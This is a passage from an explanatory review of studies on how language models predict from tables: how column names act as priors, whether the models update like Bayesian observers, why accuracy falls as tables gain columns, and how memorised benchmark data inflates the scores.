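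The models also used the column names. With ten examples, they performed much better with named columns than with anonymised ones, but with 100 examples they performed about as well with either. When Nafar and colleagues substituted unrelated names, such as "Married" for "Smoker Status", the results were the same as with anonymised columns. They concluded that retrieval and learning are two ends of a spectrum, and that a user can move a model along it by changing the number of examples and features.

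The benefit of column names was measured as the percentage by which they reduced the absolute error. Suppose a house sold for 300,000 euros, and a model estimates 340,000 without names and 310,000 with them. The error falls from 40,000 to 10,000, a reduction of 75%. A name helps only if the model knows something relevant about it, and for the Indian admissions data the median reduction was close to zero. The models also did worst on these data without examples, mostly no better than predicting the mean, although the prompt stated the mean and the standard deviation.

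The evidence is limited to three datasets, three features and old models, and Nafar and colleagues suspected that some of the models recognised the numbers even without the column names. It is also hard to tell from this kind of experiment how much weight a model gives to the names and how much to the examples, because in an ordinary dataset both point to the same relationship.

### A beam that only the names can explain

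Ma and colleagues got around this with 25 artificial tasks based on textbook formulas. One concerns how far a beam bends under a load at its centre. With the load, the length and the material fixed, the deflection is

$$y=\frac{C}{\text{width}\times\text{depth}^3}$$

where $C$ is a constant that the prompt does not reveal. Depth matters much more than width, which is why a plank bends easily when it lies flat and hardly at all when it stands on edge.

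In every example, width and depth were equal. With $C = 10^8$ and all lengths in millimetres, a 100 × 100 beam bends by 1 mm and a 200 × 200 beam by 0.0625 mm. These figures show that deflection falls with the fourth power of the size, but not which column is cubed. For a new beam with 100 in the first column and 200 in the second, the answer is 0.125 mm if the first column is the width and 0.5 mm if it is the depth. The examples fit both answers equally well, so only the column names can show which is correct.

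The researchers asked each question under three conditions. The names were correct, or exchanged, or neutral ("first geometric dimension" and "second geometric dimension"). They then compared the model's answer for an input $(u,v)$ with its answer for $(v,u)$. Their relation score $T$ takes the gap between the two answers, on a logarithmic scale, and divides it by the gap that the formula gives:

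$$T=\frac{\ln\hat{y}(u,v)-\ln\hat{y}(v,u)}{\ln f(u,v)-\ln f(v,u)}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate and $f$ the formula with the original names. The score is +1 if the estimates follow the original roles, −1 if they follow the exchanged roles, and 0 if the model treats both columns alike. For the beam, some possible pairs of answers would score as follows:

| Estimate for (100, 200) | Estimate for (200, 100) | Relation score |
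|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −1 |

The median score for the beam was 0.95 with the original names, 0.00 with neutral ones and −0.82 with exchanged ones. In all 25 tasks, the median was positive with the original names and negative with the exchanged ones. This is strong evidence that the names cause the difference, because nothing else in the prompt changed.

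A score of +1 doesn't guarantee a good estimate, since doubling both answers would leave it unchanged. Ma and colleagues therefore also compared the estimates with the value that the formula gives for the assigned names. A typical estimate was 19.5% away from that value, with models ranging from 0.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 56.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2).

### Examples that contradict the names

In 12 of the tasks, the researchers then replaced some or all of the five examples with contradicting ones. In each contradicting example, the two inputs had different values and the outcome was calculated with their roles swapped, as if the width of a beam mattered more than its depth. When all five examples were contradicting, the median relation score fell from 0 to −0.86 with neutral names and from 0.89 to −0.24 with the original names.

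The prior weight measures how much the names held the estimates back:

$$\text{prior weight}=\frac{T_{\text{original}}-T_{\text{neutral}}}{1-T_{\text{neutral}}}$$

The prior weight is 0 if the column names have no effect and 1 if the model ignores the contradicting examples entirely. With five contradicting examples, the score with neutral names is −0.86, which is 1.86 below the +1 that the original names imply. Using the original names raises the score by 0.62, so the prior weight is 0.62/1.86, or 0.33. The average prior weight over one to five contradicting examples was 0.43.

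It varied greatly between tasks. For the beam it was 0.29. For the shear strength of soil, it was 1.00, so the estimates followed the names even when every example contradicted them. The models differed just as much:

| Model | Prior weight | Fitted probability of the original roles before any contradicting example | Factor by which each contradicting example raises the odds of the exchanged roles |
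|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

The last two columns come from a model of belief that Ma and colleagues fitted to the estimates from a longer experiment, which used up to 20 contradicting examples.

### Do the models reason by Bayes' rule?

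Bayes' rule says how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. One starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), weighs it by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence (the likelihood), and ends with a revised probability (the posterior). Ma and colleagues' imaginary Bayesian observer considers just two hypotheses, the original roles and the exchanged roles. After $k$ contradicting examples, it gives the original roles the probability

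$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-kb)}}$$

The column names determine $a$, which is zero when the names are neutral. Each contradicting example has strength $b$. The predicted relation score is $2P-1$.

With the typical values for GPT-5.2, the odds start at about 4.3 to 1 in favour of the original roles. Each contradicting example divides the odds by 1.58, so after three they are almost even and the predicted score is near zero. In the separate five-example experiment, GPT-5.2's median score did cross zero between three and four contradicting examples.

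The researchers tested the observer by fitting it to prompts with at most five contradicting examples out of 20, then using it to predict the prior weights for prompts with 8, 12, 16 and 20. The predicted and observed weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.997 for four of the models. The correlation was −0.80 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose estimates moved towards the contradicting examples faster than the observer predicted.

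These correlations are weak evidence for the observer, because each rests on four points of a falling curve, and almost any other falling curve would correlate well with them. A statistical test of the overall fit did not reject the observer for any model, even DeepSeek-V3.2, so the test can't be very demanding. For single tasks, the predictions were often far off. The typical error (root mean squared error) ranged from 0.26 to 0.58 across the five models, on a scale from −1 to +1.

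The examples contain no noise, and in each contradicting example the two hypotheses imply outcomes that differ by a factor of at least 1.25. An observer who trusted the numbers would therefore drop the original roles after a single contradicting example, because all the other examples fit the exchanged roles perfectly. The fitted observer updates slowly only because $b$ is a free parameter fitted to the data. So "consistent with Bayesian updating" means that the estimates shift as if each example were weak evidence added to an initial belief, not that the models give the evidence the correct weight.

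It also does not mean that the models compute probabilities of hypotheses internally. A model that simply relied a little less on the column names with each contradicting row could produce a similar curve. Ma and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and say that testing the mechanism would require looking inside the models.

Most other tests have found evidence against Bayesian behaviour in these models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for the martingale property, which Bayesian behaviour requires. Suppose a model estimates the price of a house from ten others. If it first invents five more houses with prices, its estimate should stay the same on average, because inventing data adds no information. GPT-4 and other models of the time violated this requirement in some settings.

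*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) studied models' beliefs about dice rolls and other random draws whose true probabilities changed over time. The beliefs resembled Bayesian ones, but a rule that gradually gives older evidence less weight described them better. Such discounting makes sense when the world changes, but not for the rows of a table, whose order usually means nothing. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in a prompt. These results are a good reason not to read the curves from the beam experiment as evidence of a general Bayesian procedure, though none of them refutes the curves themselves.

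Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*: recalling a formula and fitting a pattern are competing strategies. They tested GPT-5.2 on 60 problems from five fields that required it to work out hidden quantities and then apply a known formula. In every field, adding ten examples generated by the same formula made the model less likely to derive its answer from the formula, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7% in economics but rose from 55.3% to 68.7% in geoscience, partly because the examples compensated for wrong conventions the model used when applying the formulas.

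Ma and colleagues interpret this suppression as the expected behavior of a prior that loses weight as examples accumulate. That explanation fits the geoscience results, but it fits the economics results less well, because examples that agree with a correct formula should make a Bayesian more confident in it, not less accurate. The competing-strategies account explains the drop in accuracy better, but it relies partly on classifying the model's written reasoning, which may not match its actual computation. In addition, Ma and colleagues' models answered without any written reasoning, so the two experiments may involve different processes.

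Words mattered in both experiments. When Jang and colleagues replaced the technical vocabulary with made-up terms but kept the mathematics, accuracy without examples fell to between 2.5% and 14%, depending on the field.

### When the data depart from the textbook

Relying on the names helps when the usual relationship holds. With 20 examples that could not distinguish the roles of the two inputs, Gemini 3 Flash had a weighted absolute percentage error of 17%, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But new scientific measurements are often few, and sometimes they are interesting because they contradict expectations. Ma and colleagues warn that a model with a strong prior may discount such data. On the soil task, Claude Opus 4.5 kept to the textbook roles even when all 20 examples contradicted them.

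The same could happen with the house prices. In a historic town centre, older houses may sell for more than newer ones. A model that has learned that age lowers the price could give too little weight to the ten local sales that show the opposite. Its estimate would still look reasonable to anyone who also assumes that older houses sell for less.

Ma and colleagues suggest using a model with a smaller prior weight when the data are likely to depart from established knowledge. But the model must also respond to the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest prior weight but also responded least to each contradicting example when the column names were neutral. On these figures, GPT-5.2 would have been the better choice because it had a moderate prior weight and responded most to each example. A user can also run the same rows with and without column names. If the estimates differ widely, the user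 can compare both sets with known outcomes held back from the prompt to decide which version to trust.

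## Why does accuracy fall as columns are added?

The good results on scientific data come mostly from narrow tables. Eleven of Ma and colleagues' 20 datasets had eight features or fewer, and only three had more than 15. In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki reported that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 falls as a table gets wider, until the model does no better than always guessing the most common answer. All their tasks are classification, so the finding applies to numerical estimates only if both kinds of prediction fail for the same reason.

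### How the experiment worked

Garnelo and Czarnecki began with 19 small datasets. They dropped four that the model appeared to have memorised and four on which no conventional model did better than always guessing the most common class. The remaining 11 datasets have 4 to 60 columns and 150 to 690 rows. Nine contain real data, such as sonar echoes and credit applications, and two are synthetic.

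Claude received each table as three text files in one message. One file held the features of the known rows (four fifths of the table), another held their classes, and the third held the features of the new rows. The column headers were just numbers. Claude had no tools. It could write an analysis first, but had to end with a list of one class per new row. Claude did this 25 times per table, each time with a different division into known and new rows.

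Garnelo and Czarnecki gave the same rows to eight conventional classifiers, including a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression, the counterpart of linear regression for predicting categories. To average over tables, they converted each accuracy into a score on which always guessing the most common category is 0 and the best conventional model is 1. If those two accuracies are 60% and 90%, an accuracy of 75% scores 0.5. On the original tables, Claude's mean score was 0.42.

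### Four explanations that did not hold up

Overlap between classes lowers Claude's accuracy, but Claude still does poorly without it. Garnelo and Czarnecki shifted all the rows of one class in five steps, from a position where the centres of the two classes coincided to one with a clear gap between them. Every method improved, but Claude improved least. Its score rose by 0.089 per step, compared with 0.368 for logistic regression. Even with fully separated classes, Claude got only about 40% of the way from always guessing the majority class to full accuracy, while the conventional models succeeded.

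Accuracy may also fall because comma-separated text scatters each column's values over hundreds of lines, which could make a column hard to read. Garnelo and Czarnecki added the correct answer to the table as an extra column, for known and new rows alike, so that Claude only had to find this column and copy it. Claude did so almost perfectly at most widths, even among 60 other columns. This shows that Claude can read a column in this format, but the format may still reduce accuracy when the model has to combine many columns. They tried no other format on the wide tables.

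Long decimals might also explain the fall in accuracy, since a tokeniser breaks them into many pieces. However, rounding all values to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference to the accuracy of Claude or any other method. This rules out the length of the numbers as the main cause. It provides little evidence about how well the tokens represent quantities, because rounded numbers still pass through the same tokeniser.

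Finally, Claude had to classify all the new rows in one reply, which might leave too little computation for each. Garnelo and Czarnecki split the new rows into halves and quarters and sent each part separately, always with the same known rows. The mean score was 0.422 for the whole set, 0.412 for halves and 0.407 for quarters, so smaller batches did not help. But even the quarters contained about 8 to 35 rows, depending on the table, and they did not try sending one row at a time.

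### Changing only the number of columns

Wide and narrow tables usually differ in much more than their width, such as the subject and the difficulty of the task. To vary the width alone, Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, which replaces the columns of a table with weighted sums of them:

$$z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the value in original column $i$, $z_j$ is the value in new column $j$, and the weights $w_{ji}$ are random numbers that stay the same for every row. For the house with 120 square metres, three bedrooms and an age of 15 years, the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 give 60 + 0.6 + 12 = 72.6. The weights 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 give 20.7, and the weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 give 93.9. The row "120,3,15" becomes "72.6,20.7,93.9".

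Anyone who knows the weights can recover the three original values from these three numbers by solving three equations, so no information is lost, even though the numbers look meaningless. A fourth or fifth column of this kind would add no information. If the new table has fewer columns than the original, some information is lost, but rows that were close together tend to stay close and distant rows tend to stay distant, as long as the new table is not too narrow. A method that classifies rows by their similarity can therefore still work.

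Garnelo and Czarnecki projected each of the 11 tables to 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, up to its original width. The conventional models stayed level or improved as columns were added, as expected, because wider projections keep more of the information. Claude was the only one of the nine methods that got worse. Its score fell by an average of 0.009 per column, or about 0.27 for 30 columns. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better than always guessing the most common class on most datasets.

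Only six of the 11 tables have 16 or more columns, and two of those six are synthetic. The overall correlation between number of columns and score is also weak (−0.21), partly because the tables differ so much from one another, although scores trended downwards within each table as columns were added.

A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers took artificial two-column tasks on which Claude had done well and widened them to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 columns. Each added column was a randomly weighted mixture of the original two, so the task did not get harder. At 64 columns, Claude could have ignored 62 of them, because any two would almost always have been enough to recover the original data. Claude's accuracy still fell rapidly as columns were added, while the conventional models again stayed level or improved.

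### What procedure does the model follow?

Garnelo and Czarnecki also studied how Claude classifies rows when it succeeds. They used 20 tasks with two columns, so each row could be plotted as a point. The classes formed patterns such as spirals, rings and checkerboards. Claude saw 60 points with known classes and then classified 400 points on a regular grid. They repeated this ten times with the grid points in different orders and took the majority answer for each point.

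Of the conventional classifiers, a Gaussian process matched Claude's map most closely, agreeing on 91.6% of the grid points. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the class of the closest known point, agreed on 91.0%. Both methods are based on distance, so a new point gets its class mainly from the known points around it. For house prices, this would mean looking up the most similar houses. Another model, Qwen3-235B, also behaved most like distance-based methods on these tasks.

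Similar evidence exists for numerical answers. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 examples of an unknown function with one to four inputs and asked for its value at a new point. The errors were generally close to those of a Gaussian process. The number of inputs made no noticeable difference, but four is far below the number of columns at which Claude failed. The test was also not very sensitive, because the noise in the data was as large as the variation the models had to predict.

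Garnelo and Czarnecki found no classifier that closely matched Claude's answers on the real tables. They tried 252, covering most standard methods in many settings, and none agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of the rows. They also tested whether Claude might be following an ordinary method but defaulting to the most common class more often as columns were added. Building this behaviour into each classifier raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points among the 30 closest matches.

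The 64.8% agreement is even less impressive given that Claude's accuracy on the original tables was 64.3%. Its answers agreed with those of the best-matching classifier about as often as with the correct ones, so most of the agreement could come from rows that both got right.

But the drop from 91.6% to 64.8% exaggerates the difference between narrow and wide tables. The maps used a majority vote over ten runs, which removed most of the randomness in Claude's answers, while the comparison on real tables used individual answers at the default temperature of 1. If Claude's answers vary between runs, no fixed procedure can match them perfectly. Some real tables also have up to eight classes, which makes agreement by chance less likely. Measuring how often Claude repeats its own answers on these tables would show how much of the gap comes from randomness.

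One guess is that Claude compares rows by distance in wide tables too but can't do enough arithmetic. Comparing 30 new rows exactly with each of 120 known rows takes 7,200 subtractions with two columns and 115,200 with 32. This would explain why accuracy falls even when the added columns contain nothing new, but no one has tested it, and Garnelo and Czarnecki don't settle on a mechanism.

### Columns or prompt length?

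Adding columns also makes the prompt longer, and models can get worse at using information in a long prompt even if they can still find it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems by inserting irrelevant text between the information and the question. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite everything relevant in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Inserting blank space instead of text also reduced accuracy.

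This weakens Garnelo and Czarnecki's argument that the copied answer column is evidence against a general problem with long prompts, because copying a column only requires the model to find it. However, the models that Du and colleagues tested are old, and the stronger ones often lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o, for example, lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any of the four tasks when the filler was blank space.

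The rounding experiment provides some evidence against prompt length as the cause. Its prompts averaged 17,600 tokens, compared with 32,800 when the same tables had unrounded values and an added answer column. Yet accuracy did not depend on the number of decimals. But going from 2 to 32 columns makes each row about 16 times longer, a much larger change in length than rounding can make. A direct test would pad a two-column table with blank space until it is as long as a 32-column one. If Claude also failed on the padded table, length would be the cause.

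Keeping the answers in a separate file may have made the drop in accuracy worse. To learn from the 87th known row, Claude had to connect the 87th line of one file with the 87th line of another, which is probably easier when the rows are short. When the answer column was in the table, Claude hardly needed to make this connection.

An older result suggests that such details matter. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that large models of the time could learn a linear rule for sorting rows of 16 unnamed numbers into two classes. Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than those models, yet it failed on Garnelo and Czarnecki's synthetic linear task as the number of columns grew. In the 2023 experiment, each example's class came directly after its numbers, and each prompt asked about a single new row. The standard for success was also lower, since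 the models only had to do better than chance.

### One model and a commercial interest

The evidence that accuracy falls with width comes from a single language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Qwen3-235B only on the two-column tasks, and they say their findings may not hold for future models. Each request also had a 60-second time limit, which left little room for long calculations, so the experiment does not show what Claude Opus 4.6 could do with more time.

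Other language models show related weaknesses, but the causes are harder to separate. *TabGemma* (2025) describes a language model with additional training on tables. The model fell further behind AutoGluon, a program that combines many conventional models, as tables gained either columns or rows. One explanation in the paper is that the model can read only 128,000 tokens at once, so wider rows leave space for fewer examples. This limit can't explain Claude's results, because all the known rows fitted into its prompt.

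The failure seems to come more from a lack of training on this task than from an inherent limit of language models or of tables written as text. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) continued the training of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, on about three million synthetic classification problems with 5 to 50 features. The trained model read its examples as plain text without column names, and with 8 to 512 examples its accuracy was on average within 2% of a random forest's. Its accuracy also rose steadily as the number of examples increased to 1,024. The numbers were rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 999, so part of the improvement may come from the simpler format.

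Garnelo and Czarnecki also have an interest in the outcome. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, and the two wrote a white paper, *Developing Foundation Models for Real-World Tabular Data* (2025), about Nexus, a tabular foundation model that competes with direct prompting. They cite the paper when they recommend models built specially for tables. Their interest doesn't justify dismissing the result, but it is a reason to want an independent replication, and they describe their prompts, settings and synthetic data in enough detail for one. Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, has a similar interest, but two of its employees, Çelik and Purucker, concede in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?* that no one has exhaustive benchmark results comparing language models with tabular models.

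### Why did the scientific tables turn out better?

With 100 examples, Ma and colleagues' language models were about as accurate as the best conventional models, although some of their tables had 30 features. The two experiments differed in many ways at once:

| | Garnelo and Czarnecki | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A class | A number |
| Column headers | Bare numbers | Names |
| Known outcomes | In a separate file | Directly after each example |
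| Known rows in the prompt | 120 to 552 | Up to 100 |
| New rows per prompt | 30 to 138 on the original tables | 1 |
| Median number of columns | 22 | 8 |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 |

The column names are the most obvious difference, but they can't be the whole explanation. When Ma and colleagues removed them, the median R-squared with 100 examples was still 0.825. However, most of their tables had few columns, so this result mainly shows that language models can handle a few unnamed columns, which Claude could also do.

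The three tables with 30 features are therefore the most relevant. Their column names reveal little, so they resemble Garnelo and Czarnecki's tables. With 100 examples, the language models' median R-squared was above zero on all 20 datasets, including these three. This is evidence against a general failure beyond 16 unnamed columns. Compared with the conventional models, the language models' R-squared was 0.013 higher for the solubility of drugs in polymers, 0.012 lower for their solubility in water and 0.065 lower for the formation enthalpy of hydrocarbons.

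Two of these three results are weaker evidence than they seem. In both solubility datasets, some of the drugs in the test rows also appeared among the examples. A model could therefore start from the value in a row with the same drug, which is closer to copying than to combining 30 columns. Ma and colleagues don't report any such overlap in the enthalpy data, where the language models were further behind the conventional ones than on any other dataset. We would expect this if adding columns reduces accuracy somewhat, but one dataset isn't enough to establish that it does.

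Information is also spread less evenly across real columns than across projected ones. In a table of houses, floor area alone explains much of the price, so a model can predict fairly well from one or two columns. After a random projection, every column is a mixture of all the original columns, and none is especially informative. A language model that relies on a few informative columns could therefore succeed on real tables with 30 features and fail on projected ones of the same width. The widened two-column tasks suggest that this is not the complete explanation, since two columns would have been enough there too, although nothing in those tables indicated to Claude that the other columns were redundant.

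An experiment to decide between these explanations could give several language models wide tables with numerical targets in Ma and colleagues' format, which puts each outcome next to its example and has one new row per prompt. Each model would see every table in three versions: the original, the original without column names, and a random projection with the same number of columns. Ordinary linear regression would be a useful check, because with enough examples its predictions are the same before and after such a projection. If the language models failed only on the projected version, the cause would be the mixing of the columns and not their number, and the result would matter little for the tables that people paste into a chat. If they also failed on the original columns without names, the cause would be the missing names. Padding narrower tables to the length of the wide ones would show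 how much of any remaining loss comes from the length of the prompt.

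## How much of the accuracy is memory of the dataset?

Researchers often test language models on tables that have been online for years, so the answers may be in the models' training data. Suppose the house from the earlier sections comes from a published dataset and a model correctly predicts its price of 300,000 euros. The model may be repeating the price from a row in its training data. It may also be calculating the price from another column, such as the price per square metre, since 120 × 2,500 is 300,000. Or it may be estimating the price from general patterns in house prices that it learned in training.

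Repeated rows and giveaways invalidate the test because neither will help predict the price of a house that hasn't sold yet. General knowledge of house prices also comes from training, but it will help with that prediction, so using it doesn't invalidate the test.

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test data or something that reveals the test answers. Memorisation is the ability to reproduce such data. A model can benefit from contamination without being able to reproduce a single row, so a test for memorisation can miss contamination.

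### Reciting the file

A published table is usually a text file with its rows in a fixed order, so a model can memorize it like any other text. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known tests for this. In the header test, the model is given the first rows of the file and has to reproduce the next ones exactly. The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file. The feature completion test removes a nearly unique value from a row, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and the model has to supply it. The first token test requires only the first token of the next row and compares the model's accuracy with that of always giving the most common first token.

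If a model correctly gives the exact measurements of the next flower in the dataset, that is strong evidence that it has memorised the data, because nobody can work them out from the measurements of the previous flower. Failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a model may have memorised a table and still not reproduce it in reply to a particular prompt.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced the first rows of all six well-known datasets that Bordt and colleagues tried. GPT-4 also reproduced rows from random places in four of them, which cover Titanic passengers, diabetes patients, wines and irises. It could write out the Iris and Wine datasets in full. For California Housing and Adult, a set of US census records on income, the models reproduced only the beginning of the file, which many tutorials print. Bordt and colleagues found no memorised rows in five datasets that weren't freely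 available before 2022.

A model that has memorized only the first rows of a dataset can still know a lot about the data. GPT-3.5, given only the names of the California Housing dataset and its columns, generated rows that were not copies of the real ones but had the same correlations. This could matter a great deal for numerical estimates, because zero-shot estimates often get the overall level wrong, and a model that knows a dataset this well also knows its price level.

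Some researchers read too much into these tests. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o recovered the column names of a heart disease dataset and produced realistic rows, and treats this as memorisation. The names show that GPT-4o knew the dataset, but the rows could be realistic without appearing in it.

### Does memory raise the accuracy?

To measure how memorisation affects accuracy, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same classification tasks in several formats, with 20 examples each time. One version kept the original file and named the dataset. Another changed a few digits and altered names and ID numbers. A third reworded the columns and categories, rounded the numbers and no longer named the dataset. The task stays almost the same, so accuracy should be about equal on all three if the model relies on general knowledge, and should fall on the altered versions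 if it relies on memorised rows.

| Dataset | Original | Slightly altered | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memorised, at least in part** | | | |
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| **No sign of memorisation** | | | |
| Census income, 2022 | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Intensive care | 69% | 71% | 71% |
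| Credit (FICO) | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Travel to work, 2022 | 62% | 62% | 65% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average when the memorised datasets were reworded, and did not fall on the others. Half of the total loss comes from the Titanic data, where logistic regression reached 79%. GPT-4 seemed to beat it by 17 points in the original format, but by only three after a few names and digits were changed. The effect of memory therefore depends heavily on the dataset, and was close to zero on Adult, where the models could recite only the first rows.

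These are all classification tasks, but Bordt and colleagues also ran one test with numerical answers. They gave GPT-4 the value of a share, index or currency on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the true value. The last column shows the error of a baseline that repeats the previous day's value.

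| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Previous day's value, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
| Netflix | 0.25% | 1.60% | 1.47% |
| MSCI World | 0.30% | 1.03% | 0.92% |
| Dollar to euro | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.44% |
| Dollar to yuan | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.24% |

For 2022, GPT-4 did worse than the baseline on all five series. For 2020, its error on the Nasdaq was nearly 19 times smaller, although the pandemic made share prices volatile that year. This is the clearest evidence that memory can make a numerical estimate look almost perfect, but it may not carry over to tabular data, because a time series isn't a table of separate cases and daily prices appear on many web pages.

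### Recognising a row instead of reciting it

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, argue that reciting rows is too hard a test. They gave this test to six open-weight models. On Adult, one of the most widely used datasets in machine learning, no model completed any of 250 rows. On Iris, the models completed between 1 and 182 rows. The test also has no rule for how many correct rows amount to contamination.

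Silvestri and colleagues instead use multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing is right 20% of the time. In a completion question, the model gets a real row with a fifth of its columns hidden and has to choose the right values for them. In an existence question, it gets five full rows and has to pick the only real one. They favour rows with rare combinations of values, because general patterns are less helpful for answering questions about those rows.

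They then ask the models the same questions about three altered versions of the table. In the first, they draw every column afresh, which preserves how common each value is but destroys the real rows. In the second, they replace the column names and categories with codes. In the third, they swap the values within each column, so that the oldest person becomes the youngest. They also compare the models with simple baselines that use only how common each value is.

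A model counts as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing on the original table. By this rule, all six models in the final comparison were contaminated on Adult and Titanic, five on a dataset of credit card customers and four on Iris. The method detected no contamination on the other four public datasets, including one on mushrooms from 1981.

However, a model can beat random guesses without remembering the dataset. One of the published sample questions, from the Adult data, describes a married man from India who has a professional degree, works 67 hours a week and earns more than 50,000 dollars. The model has to choose his age, occupation and capital loss. Three of the options put him in farming or fishing, one makes him an 82-year-old clerk, and the correct one makes him a 39-year-old professional. A reader who has never seen the dataset would choose the correct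 option.

The altered versions don't separate memory from common sense. On Adult, accuracy on the completion questions fell from 44–72% with the original table to 12–25% with codes, but the codes remove the clues used for common-sense guesses as well as those used for recall. The models still scored 32–57% with the redrawn columns, where there are no real rows to remember. On the original Adult table, no model did significantly better than the baselines that use only how common each value is.

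The credit card result is doubtful for a different reason. Four of the six models did better with codes than with the original names. The data include six consecutive monthly bills for each customer, so a model can probably infer a hidden bill from the others.

Silvestri and colleagues checked for false alarms with an artificial table, and the method correctly detected nothing. But that table's columns have no real-world meaning, so general knowledge couldn't have helped the model. New census records with the same columns as Adult would be a better check. The method detects whether a model has useful information about a table, and some of that information may be general knowledge, which doesn't invalidate a test. Silvestri and colleagues chose this low threshold deliberately, because they consider a benchmark compromised once a model has any usable information about it. They don't measure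 how much the contamination raises accuracy.

### Withholding a whole class

Before their experiments on wide tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised the datasets. They removed every row of one class from the known rows and asked the model to classify the removed rows. With the iris data, for example, they showed it two species and asked about flowers of the third. A conventional classifier can only answer with a class it has seen, so all eight that they tested scored zero. Claude gave the missing label almost every time for iris and a breast cancer dataset, and much of the time for wine and banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped these four datasets as memorised.

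But Claude could have inferred the missing label without memory of the data. The labels were whole numbers, and the prompt stated that they start from 0. If the known flowers belong to classes 0 and 2, the missing class is 1. If they belong to 1 and 2, it is 0. The breast cancer data have only two classes, so all the known rows carried the same label, and the prompt mentioned both class 0 and class 1. If Claude detected that the new rows were unlike the known ones, it only had to give them the other number.

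The datasets leave both explanations possible. All four are old and famous, so Claude may well remember them, and Bordt and colleagues had shown that GPT-4 could write out two of them. But their classes are also easy to tell apart, so Claude could have spotted a row that fit none of the listed classes without remembering the dataset. Running the same test on newly generated tables with equally distinct classes would show how often a model can infer a label it has never seen.

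If Claude did infer the labels, leaving out these datasets made it look worse than it is, because three of the four have 13 columns or fewer and Claude does best on narrow tables. The main result on width is less affected, because it comes from comparing each table with wider and narrower versions of itself.

### Tabula-8B and the most common class

The developers of GPT-4 and Claude don't publish their training data, so outsiders can test for contamination only by prompting the models. Tabula-8B allows a more direct check because its full training collection, about four million tables, is public. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, 2024) introduced the model, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on tables from the web and GitHub. It predicts categories, so for a numerical target it chooses one of four ranges, each covering a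 quarter of the values.

Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-evaluated Tabula-8B on 165 datasets from the data science site Kaggle. They measured lift, which is the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the most common class. On one dataset, Tabula-8B predicted with 94.9% accuracy whether a patient had had a stroke. But 94.9% of the patients had not had one, so always answering "no stroke" would have been equally accurate, and the lift was zero.

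Tabula-8B was no more accurate than always guessing the most common class on 65 of the 165 datasets (39.4%). Its median lift over that baseline was 2.5 percentage points for yes-or-no targets and −0.3 points for targets with several categories. The median lift was 32.6 points for numerical targets divided into four ranges, where the baseline is right only about a quarter of the time.

A model can have learned something even if its lift is zero. Suppose another model flags 40 of the 1,000 patients, and 20 of them did have a stroke. It gains 20 correct answers and loses 20, so its accuracy is still 94.9%. Yet half of the flagged patients had a stroke, compared with 5% of all patients, so the flags would be useful to a doctor.

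Cohen's kappa, which Gorla and Puduppully also report, can tell these two cases apart. It measures how far the agreement between predictions and outcomes exceeds what chance would produce, given how often each answer occurs:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

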